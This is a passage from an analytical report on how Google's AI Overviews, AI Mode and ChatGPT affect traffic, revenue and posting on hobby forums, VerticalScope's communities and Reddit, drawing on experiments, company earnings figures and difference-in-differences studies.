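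The AI Mode group clicked even less. Counting all searches this time, they clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google as usual. The true gap is probably wider because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. But many people in this group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed rated their overall satisfaction with their searches more than a point lower. Agarwal and Sen call this part exploratory because the people who remained were no longer a random sample.

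Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues (2026) ran the second experiment and gave its result in their title, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. Liu puts the loss in both experiments at about 40 percent of clicks on searches where an overview appears. Because two separate teams found similar losses, a quirk of one browser extension or one group of volunteers is much less likely to explain the result.

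### Why the Wikipedia figure is so much smaller

The experiments measure the loss on searches that show an overview. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measure it across all search visits to English Wikipedia, many of which overviews could not have affected. Only some of the readers were in the United States, and in 2024 Google showed overviews on only some of those readers' searches and kept changing which ones.

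Two made-up figures show how both results could be right. Suppose 40 percent of English Wikipedia's search visits came from the United States, and 30 percent of those came from searches with an overview. Overviews could then affect 12 percent of all search visits, and a 40 percent loss on that 12 percent would be 4.8 percent of the total, close to what Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found.

### What an imaginary forum would lose

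A hobby forum might get 10,000 visits a month, 6,000 from Google and 4,000 from regulars with a bookmark. If Similarweb's figure of 43 percent applies, about 2,580 of the Google visits would have come through searches that now have an overview. If 40 percent of those disappear, the forum loses about 1,030 visits, which is about 17 percent of its search visits and 10 percent of all its visits.

The experiment offers a rough test of the 17 percent. Across all searches, with or without an overview, the April draft gives 0.52 clicks for people who saw Google as usual and 0.64 for people whose overviews the extension had hidden, a loss of 19 percent. Counting each person's clicks over the full two weeks gives about 15 percent, partly because the people without overviews happened to search slightly less. So 17 percent is a decent estimate for the average American website. A particular forum could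 be far from average, and changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a lot:

| Imaginary forum | Visits from search | Searches with an overview | Clicks lost on those searches | Fall in all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 43% | 40% | 10% |
| More regulars, fewer strangers | 30% | 43% | 40% | 5% |
| Overviews on most searches | 60% | 84% | 40% | 20% |
| Smaller loss on long questions | 60% | 43% | 25% | 6% |
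| Larger loss on each search | 60% | 43% | 58% | 15% |

Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit that found overviews on 84 percent of Google searches about baby care and pregnancy. Those searches come from worried beginners asking how to look after something, so questions about fish or chickens might well trigger overviews just as often. In February 2026, Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, estimated that overviews reduce clicks to pages at the top of the results by 58 percent. Its estimate ten months earlier was 34.5 percent, according to PPC Land. Ahrefs' method can't separate the effect of overviews from other changes in search, so the 58 percent is best treated as a high estimate.

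A loss of 10 percent is relative to a world without overviews, but a forum owner looking at traffic charts compares this year with last. Overviews already appeared on 15 percent of searches a year before Similarweb's count, so some of the loss had happened by then. The year-on-year fall would be about 12 percent of search visits, or 7 percent of all visits.

The calculation also assumes that the forum loses clicks at the same rate as other websites. If overviews cite its threads often, it could lose fewer or even gain some, as some Reddit communities appear to have done. The experiments covered only desktop computers, and phones may be worse for forums. Chapekis and colleagues point out that a phone may show none of an overview's sources until the user taps to see more.

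The riskiest assumption is probably that people keep using Google as much as before. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) followed 45,386 American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. After a household started using ChatGPT, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, then fell. Between 20 and 30 weeks later, they were about 39 percent below their earlier average.

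Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, so something else might explain the fall in their searches. Shi and colleagues also looked at February 5, 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Households that already used ChatGPT without an account showed no detectable change in their searches overall, but those that had searched least before cut back by 3.7 searches a week, or 36 percent.

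ChatGPT sends little of this traffic back. Over the ten months, 74 percent of the households that used it had no recorded clicks from it to outside sites, compared with 10 percent for Google. If the imaginary forum's readers also made 10 percent fewer Google searches, the two effects together would cut its search visits by about 25 percent and its total visits by about 15 percent. Shi and colleagues suggest that searches for a discussion may be harder to replace than searches for a product or a piece of writing, which would help forums, but they didn't test this directly.

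### Google's reply

Google disputes these findings and said Pew's study relied on a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. Liz Reid, the executive who announced AI Overviews, has argued that the clicks websites still receive are "higher-quality" and come from people who have clearer intentions and stay longer. Her colleague Nick Fox said in May 2025 that from Google's point of view "the web is thriving".

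The complaint about Pew has some merit, since the searches with overviews did differ from those without. Pew's raw click rates, 8 percent with overviews and 15 percent without, amount to a fall of 47 percent. The randomised experiments, which avoid this problem, found a loss of about 40 percent. Pew probably overstated the effect a little, but not by enough for Google to dismiss it.

The claim about quality is harder to check, because Google defines higher-quality visits as those that last longer or show more intent to buy, and only Google sees most of the data. But if overviews mainly remove pointless visits, the remaining ones should look better on average. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people with and without overviews used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. They found no meaningful differences,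 so the visits that overviews prevented seem to have been about as good as those that remained.

Those measures are a poor guide to the visits a forum most needs. A keeper who reads one thread for ten minutes and never returns scores better on all three than a beginner who registers immediately and posts a question the next day. So Google could be right about forums even if it is wrong about the average website.

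Google's supporters also argue that easier answers lead people to search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, about five more than people who didn't, but that difference is well within the range of chance. Even if overviews did cause the five extra searches, they would make up for only a small part of the lost clicks.

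## Have independent hobby forums lost readers, and why?

The imaginary forum lost about a tenth of its visits to AI Overviews. Owners of real forums rarely publish their traffic, so the best evidence comes from VerticalScope, a company listed on the Toronto stock exchange that owns more than 1,200 online enthusiast communities. They cover subjects that people spend a lot of money on, such as cars, outdoor pursuits and home improvement. VerticalScope's audience fell by almost a third between the summers of 2024 and 2025. AI answers probably caused part of that fall, but much of it looks like the end of a boom in 2023 and 2024, when Google sent forums many more readers.

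### VerticalScope's readers and revenue

VerticalScope counts anyone who visits one of its sites at least once in a calendar month as a monthly active user, whether or not they register or post. The total passed 100 million in the third quarter of 2023 (VerticalScope, 2023). The company reported a record 122 million for the second quarter of 2024 and the same figure for the third (VerticalScope, 2024). The total then fell to 114 million in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 90 million by the second quarter of 2025 (VerticalScope, 2025).

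| Quarter | Monthly active users (millions) | Revenue (US$ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | just over 100 | 15.5 |
| Q2 2024 | 122 | 16.7 |
| Q3 2024 | 122 | 17.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 114 | 19.9 |
| Q1 2025 | about 104 | 13.6 |
| Q2 2025 | 90 | 14.5 |
| Q3 2025 | 83 | 14.7 |
| Q4 2025 | 86 | 15.4 |
| Q1 2026 | about 85 | 11.6 |
| Q2 2026 | about 103 | 13.8 |

The user figures for the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 are calculated from the percentage changes the company gave. Revenue peaks before Christmas, so each quarter is best compared with the same quarter a year earlier.

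VerticalScope's executives were optimistic throughout. *Earnings call transcript* (2025) records a target of 10 percent organic growth in users for 2025. In November, with users down 32 percent from a year earlier, the chief executive Chris Goodridge told investors that the worst was behind them, because October had brought more than 90 million users (MarketBeat, *VerticalScope Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). The average for the whole quarter was 86 million, so November and December can't have averaged more than 84 million.

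VerticalScope's revenue fell 17 percent in the third quarter of 2025, about half as much as its audience. Revenue from automatic advertising auctions, which pay each time an advert appears, fell by $4.1 million to just over $7 million, while revenue from advertising sold directly to companies rose 3 percent. The company had also bought Ritual, an app for ordering food from local restaurants, which lifted its e-commerce revenue by 40 percent. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how the forums themselves are doing.

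The auction figure gives a rough idea of what a reader is worth. Just over $7 million from 83 million users over three months comes to about 2.8 cents per user per month. At that rate, a hobby forum with 20,000 monthly users would earn about $560 a month, and losing a third of them would cost it nearly $190. A volunteer with no sales team might earn less, but the loss could still leave the owner paying a hosting bill that adverts used to cover.

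### Google raised the starting point

In May 2023, Google announced that its search results would show more first-hand material from forums and social media, including hard-to-find material it called "hidden gems". Forums gained readers quickly over the following year. VerticalScope's forum audience grew 42 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2024, reaching 83 million. Its founder, Rob Laidlaw, attributed the growth to people's desire for authentic perspectives. In May 2026, Goodridge told investors that the company's communities benefit when Google changes its products to direct people to forums.

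Those 83 million forum users were part of a total of 122 million. The other 39 million visited the company's other sites, which include editorial and product review sites. By coincidence, the company's total across all its sites in the third quarter of 2025 was also 83 million, so confusing the two figures would make it seem that the forums had lost no users.

The 2024 announcement also makes it possible to estimate the level before the boom. Forums must have had about 58 million users in the second quarter of 2023, and the other sites about 41 million. All of the growth over the next year came from forums, while the other sites shrank slightly. The announcement for the same quarter of 2025 gives only a total, so how many forum users remained that summer depends on what happened to the other sites:

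| If the other sites' 39 million users... | Forum users in Q3 2025 | Compared with about 58 million in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| stayed the same | 44 million | down about a quarter |
| fell by 32 percent, like the total | 56 million | down slightly |
| fell by half | 63 to 64 million | up about 9 percent |

Any of these could be right. Goodridge has told analysts that AI can easily replace pages that answer simple questions about recipes or prices, which suggests the other sites may have done worse than the forums. VerticalScope's forums lost readers from the 2024 peak in all three cases, though they may not have lost any since 2023.

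### Some of the new readers came from adverts

VerticalScope's user figures for 2026 may overstate any recovery in readership. In late 2025 the company began testing AudienceEngine, software for finding likely readers on other platforms and paying to bring them to its sites. *Posts year-over-year MAU and Adjusted EBITDA growth* (2026) reports a 14 percent rise in users for the second quarter, but it also has a new definition of monthly active users. That definition refers to a blended audience that includes visitors acquired through paid channels, and warns that the number is "not solely indicative of community engagement". The older definition had no such warning.

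If about 13 million of the 103 million users, or one in eight, came through adverts, the audience that arrived without them was the same size as a year earlier. If more did, the forums were still losing readers. The company hasn't published the share. When David McFadgen, an analyst at ATB Cormark, asked which channels the new visitors came from, Goodridge mentioned social media and display advertising networks but declined to give more detail, according to MarketBeat's *VerticalScope Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). McFadgen complained that investors therefore couldn't see a bad quarter coming.

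The company's revenue was $11.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, down 15 percent, with users down 18 percent. In the second quarter users rose 14 percent but revenue still fell 5 percent, so the company earned about 17 percent less per user. Executives had already told investors that visitors from the new traffic sources brought in less from auctioned adverts than search visitors had.

The total also rises when VerticalScope buys more sites, which it did six times in 2025, and when it translates existing threads into languages such as German, Spanish and Polish. A German motorcyclist who reads a machine translation of an American thread counts as a user, so the total can rise even if fewer American motorcyclists are reading the forum.

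### Did the majority of readers stop coming from Google?

Goodridge said in November 2025 that most users now came from sources other than Google. That could happen even if the forums gained no visitors. If a forum has 60 visitors from Google and 40 from elsewhere, and it loses half of its Google visitors, 57 percent of its remaining visitors come from elsewhere.

VerticalScope reports that its direct users, who reach a site without following a link from a search engine or another website, were up nearly 60 percent in October 2025 from a year earlier. This is good evidence that regulars haven't deserted the company's forums, but the count can include other visitors. Analytics software usually counts visitors as direct when it can't tell where they came from, which can include people who tapped a link in a messaging app and some automated visitors. The company removes bots from its count but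 concedes that it may miss some. The count also leaves out some regulars. Goodridge said in May 2026 that a healthy portion of the company's Google visitors had searched for a community by name, and the company counts these regulars as search traffic.

His remark about the majority allows a rough estimate of the loss from Google. If it held for the third quarter of 2025, Google supplied fewer than 42 million of that quarter's 83 million users. The total had fallen by 39 million in a year. If the other sources together didn't shrink, the number of users coming from Google must have fallen by at least 39 million, a drop of at least 48 percent.

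### AI Overviews explain only some of the loss

AI Overviews alone can't plausibly have halved the number of readers from Google. Similarweb found them on about 15 percent of US searches in July 2025. If they cut clicks on those searches by 40 percent, as the randomised experiments found, the loss would be 6 percent of search visits. Even if they had appeared on 84 percent of the searches that lead to VerticalScope's sites, as in the audit of baby-care questions, the loss would be about 34 percent. People switching from Google to chatbots would add to the loss, but probably not enough to bring it to half.

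The timing also suggests a cause other than AI overviews. US searchers began to see overviews in May 2024, but VerticalScope's audience stayed at its record through that September, then fell quickly over the first three quarters of 2025. In MarketBeat's *VerticalScope Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Vince Bellissimo linked difficult comparisons with earlier periods to Google's March 2025 core update, a broad change in how Google ranks pages. The drop had started before March, though. Reddit also had trouble with a Google algorithm change in late 2024, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Finanical Growth Attributed To Performance Ad Revenue* (2025), but its search traffic had recovered by early 2025.

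Between July 2025 and July 2026, the share of searches with an AI overview almost tripled. If overviews had been the main cause of VerticalScope's lost search traffic, that traffic should have kept falling steeply, but Bellissimo described the company's unpaid traffic as stabilised in early 2026. Although he had good reason to reassure investors, a further collapse in search traffic would have been hard to hide because it would have shown up in advertising revenue.

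Goodridge blames overviews for some of the loss. He told analysts that they had captured the "surface type questions" that used to bring people to the forums incidentally, while complicated questions that call for opinions still brought readers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' prediction that AI answers replace facts more easily than discussion. The two causes also overlap, because Google's promotion put forum threads in front of people who only wanted a quick fact, the same people an overview could satisfy best. A forum could lose the same reader to either change, so total traffic figures can't separate their effects.

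A forum owner can get better evidence from Google's Search Console, a free tool that records how often a site's pages appear in search results, where they rank, and how many people click. If a thread about gearbox noise still appears third and just as often as before but gets half the clicks, an AI overview may well be the cause. If the thread has dropped to the second page, Google's ranking is the more likely cause. VerticalScope must have these records for over a thousand communities, and publishing even a summary of them would explain more than its quarterly totals do.

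### Losing readers without losing posts

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told shareholders that swings in search traffic "primarily affect logged-out users". People must log in to post on Reddit, so the readers it lost in late 2024 weren't its active contributors. The same is probably true of most hobby forums in the short run.

VerticalScope doesn't report on its investor calls how many posts its forums get. Its closest figures on posting concern Fora Frank, an AI assistant that replies inside threads and helps members ask better questions. VerticalScope reports that new users post about 40 percent more when Frank has replied to them, and that engagement with a thread more than triples when someone mentions Frank. Neither number shows that Frank caused the difference. A newcomer usually has to post before getting a reply, so the people Frank answers may have been keener to begin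 with, and lively threads give people more chances to mention Frank. The Wikipedia homepage experiment, which did assign newcomers at random, produced only modest gains.

Still, a company that builds software to get more people posting presumably thinks it needs more posts. It could settle the question by publishing how many new members write a first post each month.

### What do smaller owners report?

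A volunteer who runs a hobby forum, such as one about carnivorous plants, doesn't have VerticalScope's sales team, engineers or advertising money, and is unlikely to publish quarterly accounts. Evidence about such forums comes mostly from what their owners post when something goes wrong, and from owners trying to sell.

VerticalScope buys forums, so it hears from many independent owners. Goodridge said in late 2025 that more owners were approaching the company, which he linked to how smaller companies were coping with changes in the industry. In March 2026 he said that the changes of 2025 had affected many of the forums it might buy and made them harder to price. Sellers want a price based on the last twelve months' earnings, while VerticalScope looks at what the forum earns now. That difference matters mainly when earnings have been falling, which suggests that many small forums had a bad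 2025. However, this evidence comes from a buyer who would like to pay less, and it covers only forums whose owners are willing to sell.

Goodridge also said that many of these owners had first talked to the company two to four years earlier. Owners considering a sale in 2022 or 2023 can't have been reacting to AI Overviews, though falling traffic may have persuaded them to go through with it.

The website overfishing.org, which has since closed, began to decline in late 2023, according to its owner. Google didn't turn on AI overviews for US searchers in general until May 2024, so they can't have started the decline, though they may have made it harder for the site to recover. Some readers may have switched to ChatGPT, then a year old, but Google's ranking system is a likelier cause. Many small websites lost much of their search traffic because of an update in September 2023, but the timing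 alone can't prove that it caused this site's decline.

Accounts like this are useful because owners know things about their sites that outside researchers can't see. But an owner who checks the traffic chart after reading about AI Overviews will tend to blame them. Forum-software communities such as XenForo's have a different bias, because most people posting there still run a forum, and those who gave up in 2024 have little reason to return and explain why.

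### Facebook, Discord and Reddit

Hobbyists began moving their conversations from forums to other services long before AI chatbots could answer their questions. Facebook groups became popular in the early 2010s, and the chat service Discord opened in 2015. Both are easy to join and free to run. Search engines can't index most of what people post there, so a good answer about a leaking aquarium filter helps the few people in the channel that evening but is hard for others to find later.

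This kind of migration mainly takes regulars and their posts, and it should cause a slow decline over many years. VerticalScope's forum audience instead jumped 42 percent in a year, and then the company's total audience dropped by a third. Its direct users, who are the most likely to be regulars, increased while search visitors fell. So migration doesn't explain what happened to VerticalScope's readers in 2025, though it could easily explain why a small forum had only a dozen active members by then.

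Reddit is a closer rival, because its threads are public and Google promoted them too. A results page that shows a Reddit thread has less room for an independent forum, and Reddit may have gained more than VerticalScope in the 2024 boom. But VerticalScope also grew, so in that year at least, Reddit's growth didn't stop other forums from gaining readers.

### The Online Safety Act

In Britain, some owners said they closed their forums because of the Online Safety Act. The act applies to sites where users can see what others post, including small hobby forums, and it can apply to foreign sites with many British users. Each site had to assess its risk of illegal content by March 16, 2025, and then put protections in place. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has said it expects less from small, low-risk services,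 but volunteers who run forums still have to work out what the law requires.

In December 2024, Dee Kitchen, who ran the London cycling forum LFGSS and the software behind about 300 other small communities, announced plans to close them all before the duties took effect. The Hamster Forum also announced its closure and cited the Act. Its owners decided the paperwork wasn't worth it, even though hamster keepers are a very low-risk group.

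These cases are good evidence about the forums concerned, because the owners gave their reasons at the time and the closures fit the date of the law. The Act can't explain a fall in readers at American car forums, and it affects decisions to close more than traffic. Falling traffic could add to its effect, though, because a forum with plenty of new members might find someone to do a risk assessment, while the owner of a quiet one might take the new law as a reason to stop.

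### Crawlers that overload small servers

AI companies also use crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, to gather training data or answer users' questions. Crawlers can make a forum slow or unusable even when the number of human readers hasn't changed.

A forum usually builds each page when someone asks for it, by looking up the posts, the members' names and their signatures in a database. It can save copies of popular pages, but a crawler goes through the whole archive, so the forum also has to build pages for threads that nobody has opened in years. Wikimedia reported in April 2025 that bots made about 35 percent of its page views but accounted for 65 percent of its most resource-intensive traffic, for much the same reason.

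VerticalScope uses a service called TollBit to block AI crawlers or send them to a payment page. Between late September 2025 and the end of January 2026 it blocked 415 million attempts, and in May 2026 Goodridge reported another 275 million over three months. In one week in the autumn of 2025, crawler attempts outnumbered users on some sites by up to 13 to 1. This ratio slightly overstates the problem, because every crawler request is counted separately, while a person who may read ten pages in a visit is counted once.

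The 275 million attempts in three months average about 2,500 a day for each of the 1,200 communities, or one every 35 seconds. A cheap server can handle that, but problems arise when a crawler sends a day's worth of requests in a few minutes. In July 2024 Kyle Wiens, who runs the repair site iFixit, complained that Anthropic's crawler had visited it about a million times in 24 hours, or more than eleven times a second. iFixit is a sizeable business with engineers, but on a hobby forum the person who deals with crawlers is probably also the one who approves new members and bans spammers.

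A site that keeps timing out will annoy people, but there is little evidence on how many readers forums lose this way. Some owners may also respond by requiring visitors to log in before they can read anything. That would stop crawlers, but it would also hide the archive from Google, and so from beginners who would have found it there and joined. The forum's search traffic would then collapse, and the drop would look the same on a chart as one caused by AI Overviews.

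### Members who grow old and volunteers who tire

Hobby forums depend on a few people doing unpaid work for many years. They retire, fall ill, lose interest or get tired of arguments. Direct evidence on this is thin, but some owners talked to VerticalScope about selling years before AI overviews existed, which suggests that some had been thinking of leaving for a while.

Ageing is hard to separate from a shortage of newcomers, because a forum always loses regulars and stays the same size only if it replaces them. For example, a forum with 120 regulars that loses a fifth of them each year and gains 24 new ones stays the same size. If the number of new regulars halves to 12 a year, the forum has 108 regulars after one year, 98 after two and 91 after three. Members would notice long-standing regulars leaving and might well blame age, even though people were leaving at the same rate as before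 and the forum was shrinking because fewer were joining.

### How to find out

Counting total posts on a few forums would miss most of the effect of AI search summaries for years. Researchers should count first-time posters, because that number would change within months, and compare it with visits from search. If visits fell while the number of first-time posters held steady, the summaries would mainly have removed people who wanted a quick fact.

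Researchers would also need many forums. If 20 people a month write their first post on a forum, chance alone will typically move that number by four or five, which is more than 20 percent. A 17 percent loss of newcomers would therefore look much like a slow month. Across 200 such forums, the monthly total would be 4,000, and chance would move it by only about 63, or 1.6 percent. Events that affect many forums at once would add more noise, so researchers would still need a comparison group.

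Google launched overviews in the European Union ten months after the United States, so researchers could compare American and German forums about the same hobby, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared Wikipedia articles. The European launch came in the same month as the core update that VerticalScope blames, so a German forum's own before-and-after figures would combine the effects of both. American forums went through the update without a new launch, so a difference-in-differences comparison would remove the update's effect, provided that it affected forums in both languages alike. Google's earlier promotion makes that doubtful, and researchers would have to check where the forums ranked.

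The other explanations should look different in the data:

| Cause | What should change first | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Clicks from Google, while the forum's position in the results holds steady | After each country's launch |
| A change in Google's ranking | The forum's position in the results | Within weeks of an update |
| A move to Discord or Facebook | Posts by regulars | Gradually, from the 2010s |
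| The Online Safety Act | Closures and restrictions on British users | Around March 2025 and later |
| Crawlers | The speed of the site, then visits of every kind | During bursts of requests |
| Volunteer fatigue | Moderation and replies to newcomers | Gradually |

The sample would have to include forums that closed, or it would leave out those that declined most. Researchers could count first posts without asking anyone for private data, because forums show a date beside each post and often a joining date beside each member, and the Internet Archive has copies of some sites that no longer exist.

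The search figures are more urgent because Search Console keeps only 16 months of records. In December 2026, an owner can see back to about August 2025. Owners who didn't save their figures from before May 2024 can no longer compare search traffic before and after the American launch. The best hope is that some forum owners kept theirs in a spreadsheet.

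## Do people post less in Reddit communities since AI answers arrived?

Researchers have found little sign that people stopped posting on Reddit after AI answers arrived. Comments even rose in the communities that Google's AI Overviews can cite, although that gain had faded by the end of 2025. Reddit has communities for aquariums, bonsai, woodworking and most other hobbies, so it is the nearest thing to a large sample of hobby forums that researchers have studied. Anyone can count its posts in a public archive called Arctic Shift, while most forum owners keep their search figures private. But none of these researchers measured hobby communities separately, and Reddit has advantages with Google that independent forums lack.

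### Comments rose where Google could cite them

Zhang and colleagues counted daily comments from January 2024 to July 2025 in 105,012 public communities that each had at least ten new posts in December 2023. Google's overviews can cite 70,683 of these communities. The other 34,329 are the comparison group, made up of adult communities, where more than half of the December posts carried an over-18 label. To check that Google keeps adult communities out of its overviews, the researchers manually searched Google for 1,000 post titles, half from each group. None of the overviews that appeared cited an adult community.

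They dated the start of the effect to August 15, 2024, when Google took overviews to six more countries. The average community's comments per day changed like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General communities, which overviews can cite | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult communities, which they can't | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore about 12.6 extra comments a day, or 12.0 percent of the general communities' earlier average. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent. Since the two percentages nearly match, the gain seems to have come from more people commenting rather than from regulars writing more.

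Smaller communities gained most in relative terms:

| Members in December 2023 | Extra comments a day | Rise in comments | Rise in commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 238 | 0.7 | 49% | 61% |
| 239 to 2,080 | 6.1 | 56% | 77% |
| 2,081 to 12,385 | 11.1 | 36% | 42% |
| More than 12,385 | 35.3 | 10% | 9% |

In the second row, an average community went from about 11 comments a day to about 17, an increase its members would notice. The estimate of 0.7 in the first row is less certain, because its margin of error is almost as large. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as the discovery effect in small communities.

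The researchers also counted new posts and the people who wrote them, and found no detectable change in either. On Reddit a post opens a thread, often with a question or a photograph, and comments are the replies. A reader who follows a link from an overview lands in an existing thread, where the easiest way to contribute is to comment, perhaps to say that the same thing happened to their own fish. Such comments can correct or update an old thread, but a forum also needs new questions like Krystal's, and the overviews don't seem to have brought more of those. The total could have stayed flat because some beginners took their answer from the overview and never asked, while others discovered the community and asked there.

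### Are adult communities a fair comparison?

Adult communities differ from a fishkeeping community. Their members mostly share pictures and videos, and they write fewer than a third as many comments. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found about 98 percent of the people who take part in adult communities never appear in general ones. Because of this separation, few people can have moved from one group to the other and distorted both sides of the comparison. But it also means that an event can bring people into general communities and leave adult ones untouched. The United States held a presidential election in November 2024, and comments in general communities peaked the following February. Excluding February lowers the estimate only to 11.2 percent, but that doesn't rule out an effect of the election, because political arguments lasted longer than a month. Still, politics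 is a poor explanation for the gains of communities with a thousand members.

About a quarter of the 12.6 comments a day comes from the fall in the adult communities. If those communities declined for reasons specific to them, the overviews' effect on general communities was closer to 9 comments a day. If all of Reddit would otherwise have shrunk by the same 11 percent as the adult communities, the effect was about 20. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, which was positive.

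Zhang and colleagues also calculated how far the two groups' trends could have diverged for other reasons before their result became uncertain. The rise in comments becomes uncertain if any later divergence was more than 30 percent as large as the biggest one before the launch, and for commenters the limit is 50 percent. The Wikipedia study had similar limits, of 35 and 40 percent. A divergence as large as the biggest earlier one would therefore put the 12 percent in doubt. However, the number of commenters in general communities was falling slightly relative to adult ones in early 2024, before any country had overviews, so that trend can't have produced the later rise.

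Overviews also affected adult communities, which complicates the comparison. When the researchers searched for the 500 titles from adult communities, 190 of the searches produced an overview, and all of those overviews drew on other sources. An adult community's link then sits below a summary that sends readers elsewhere. The study therefore compares communities that Google can cite with communities that it can't, and both are exposed to overviews.

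A hobby forum whose threads Google often cites resembles Reddit's general communities. For a forum that Google almost never cites, the adult communities may be the better guide. Their comments fell by 11 percent, but that fall may have had nothing to do with overviews. There is therefore little reason to predict either the same fall or a 12 percent gain for a clock-repair forum.

### Search goods, experience goods and AI Mode

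Zhang and colleagues use a distinction the economist Phillip Nelson drew in 1970 to explain why comments rose on Reddit when visits to Wikipedia fell. Buyers can judge a search good before using it, as with the length of a plank, but can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. The name "search good" has nothing to do with search engines. Online, facts that a summary can replace, such as sports scores, are search goods, and discussions worth reading in full are experience goods.

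The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to classify the communities by name, title and description. A community counted as a search good if someone who could only read the posts, with no comments or interaction, would still get most of the value. The model classified 59,450 communities as search goods and 45,525 as experience goods. Its instructions list "hobby exchange" as an example of experience, along with advice-seeking and debates.

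That label only partly fits hobbies, since fishkeepers ask for simple numbers and also argue about water conditioners. The model gave each community a single label without reading its threads, and some communities are hard to classify. The paper's example of a community for quick factual answers is one for people learning the programming language Python, yet the instructions list "interactive learning" under experience. Still, the results were much the same when the researchers kept only the 81 percent of communities the model labelled with high confidence.

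Both groups gained from overviews, but experience communities gained 17.6 comments a day and search-good communities 7.7. That fits the theory. Zhang and colleagues then extended their data to December 2025, four months after AI Mode's worldwide launch, and found that the additional gain for experience communities had disappeared. Their summary figure, a reduction of 102 percent, sounds as if comments in these communities had fallen below where they started. They hadn't, as the coefficients show:

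1. Before AI Mode, search-good communities had 7.67 extra comments a day. Experience communities had 9.54 on top of that, which makes 17.21.
2. After AI Mode, the gain for search-good communities fell by 2.91, to 4.76.
3. The additional gain for experience communities fell by 9.71, from 9.54 to −0.17.
4. Experience communities were therefore left with 4.76 − 0.17, or about 4.6 extra comments a day.

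| Type of community | Extra comments a day before AI Mode | After | Extra commenters a day before AI Mode | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience goods | 17.2 | 4.6 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| Search goods | 7.7 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

So the gain shrank by almost three quarters but stayed positive on average over the last four months of 2025. The average may overstate the gain at the end of that period, because by November the monthly estimates for all communities together were indistinguishable from zero. Reddit had begun checking the ages of British users in late July, under the Online Safety Act. If this put people off adult communities, it would have widened the gap between the two groups and made the remaining gain look bigger than it was.

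It is unclear whether AI Mode erased most of the gain. Zhang and colleagues argue against one alternative, that people had come to trust AI answers more. Growing trust, they say, would have eroded the gain slowly and hurt factual communities first, whereas the monthly figures held steady from April to July 2025 and dropped only after the August launch. That is a fair argument against trust, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Americans had been able to use AI Mode since May, with no visible drop before August. Similarweb also found that AI Mode handled just under 7 percent of Google searches as late as October 2026, so it would be surprising if a feature that few people used had wiped out most of the effect within months. A change in how often Google cited or ranked Reddit could also have caused the drop, and the researchers had no click data to distinguish that from the effect of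 AI Mode.

Reddit's own figures have since got worse. Its daily users stalled at 130.3 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Visits from search engines then fell by more than a million a week on average in October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*). Reddit warned that if this continued, its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter, or at least 13 million people. Most of them probably read without posting, but the discovery effect depends on search engines sending new people to Reddit, so it can't last long if they send fewer every week.

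### What Reddit has that a small forum lacks

Google signed a deal to license Reddit's content in February 2024, three months before overviews reached all American searchers. Volunteer-run forums have no such contract. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the deal could explain their result by treating the day it was signed as the launch date of overviews and comparing the 30 days before and after. The difference was negligible, at −0.14 comments a day, which rules out an immediate jump. The test doesn't show whether the deal later made Google more likely to cite Reddit. If it did, that would help explain the gain without ruling out the effect of overviews.

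Google's overviews cite Reddit often. In the researchers' check, 285 of the 500 titles from general communities triggered an overview, and all 285 overviews cited a general Reddit community. The rate for ordinary questions must be lower, because searching for the exact title of a Reddit post is likely to bring up Reddit. A forum owner could run the same test in an afternoon with the titles of 50 old threads, to see how many trigger an overview and how often those overviews cite the forum.

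New readers can also join in more easily on Reddit. One account works in nearly every public community, so someone who already comments on football can immediately answer a question about orchids. On most independent forums, they would have to register, confirm an email address and sometimes wait for approval. If overviews sent equal numbers of new readers to both, Reddit would probably get more comments from them.

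### Did people ask fewer questions after ChatGPT?

ChatGPT came out almost eighteen months before overviews reached all American searchers, and people who ask a chatbot may never see a search page. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examines whether people asked fewer questions on Reddit after ChatGPT came out. It covers 26 communities where a good answer is a fact, a procedure or a diagnosis, such as those for legal advice, personal finance, car repairs and questions to vets. It compares these with 90 hobby communities of similar size, including those for aquariums, bonsai, orchids, bearded dragons and woodworking.

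They counted each community's posts from December 2021 to May 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in the same six months a year later. Comparing the same months keeps changes in posting around tax season from being mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT. Posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4 percent to a rise of about 14 percent, so chance could easily produce a rise of that size, but the interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

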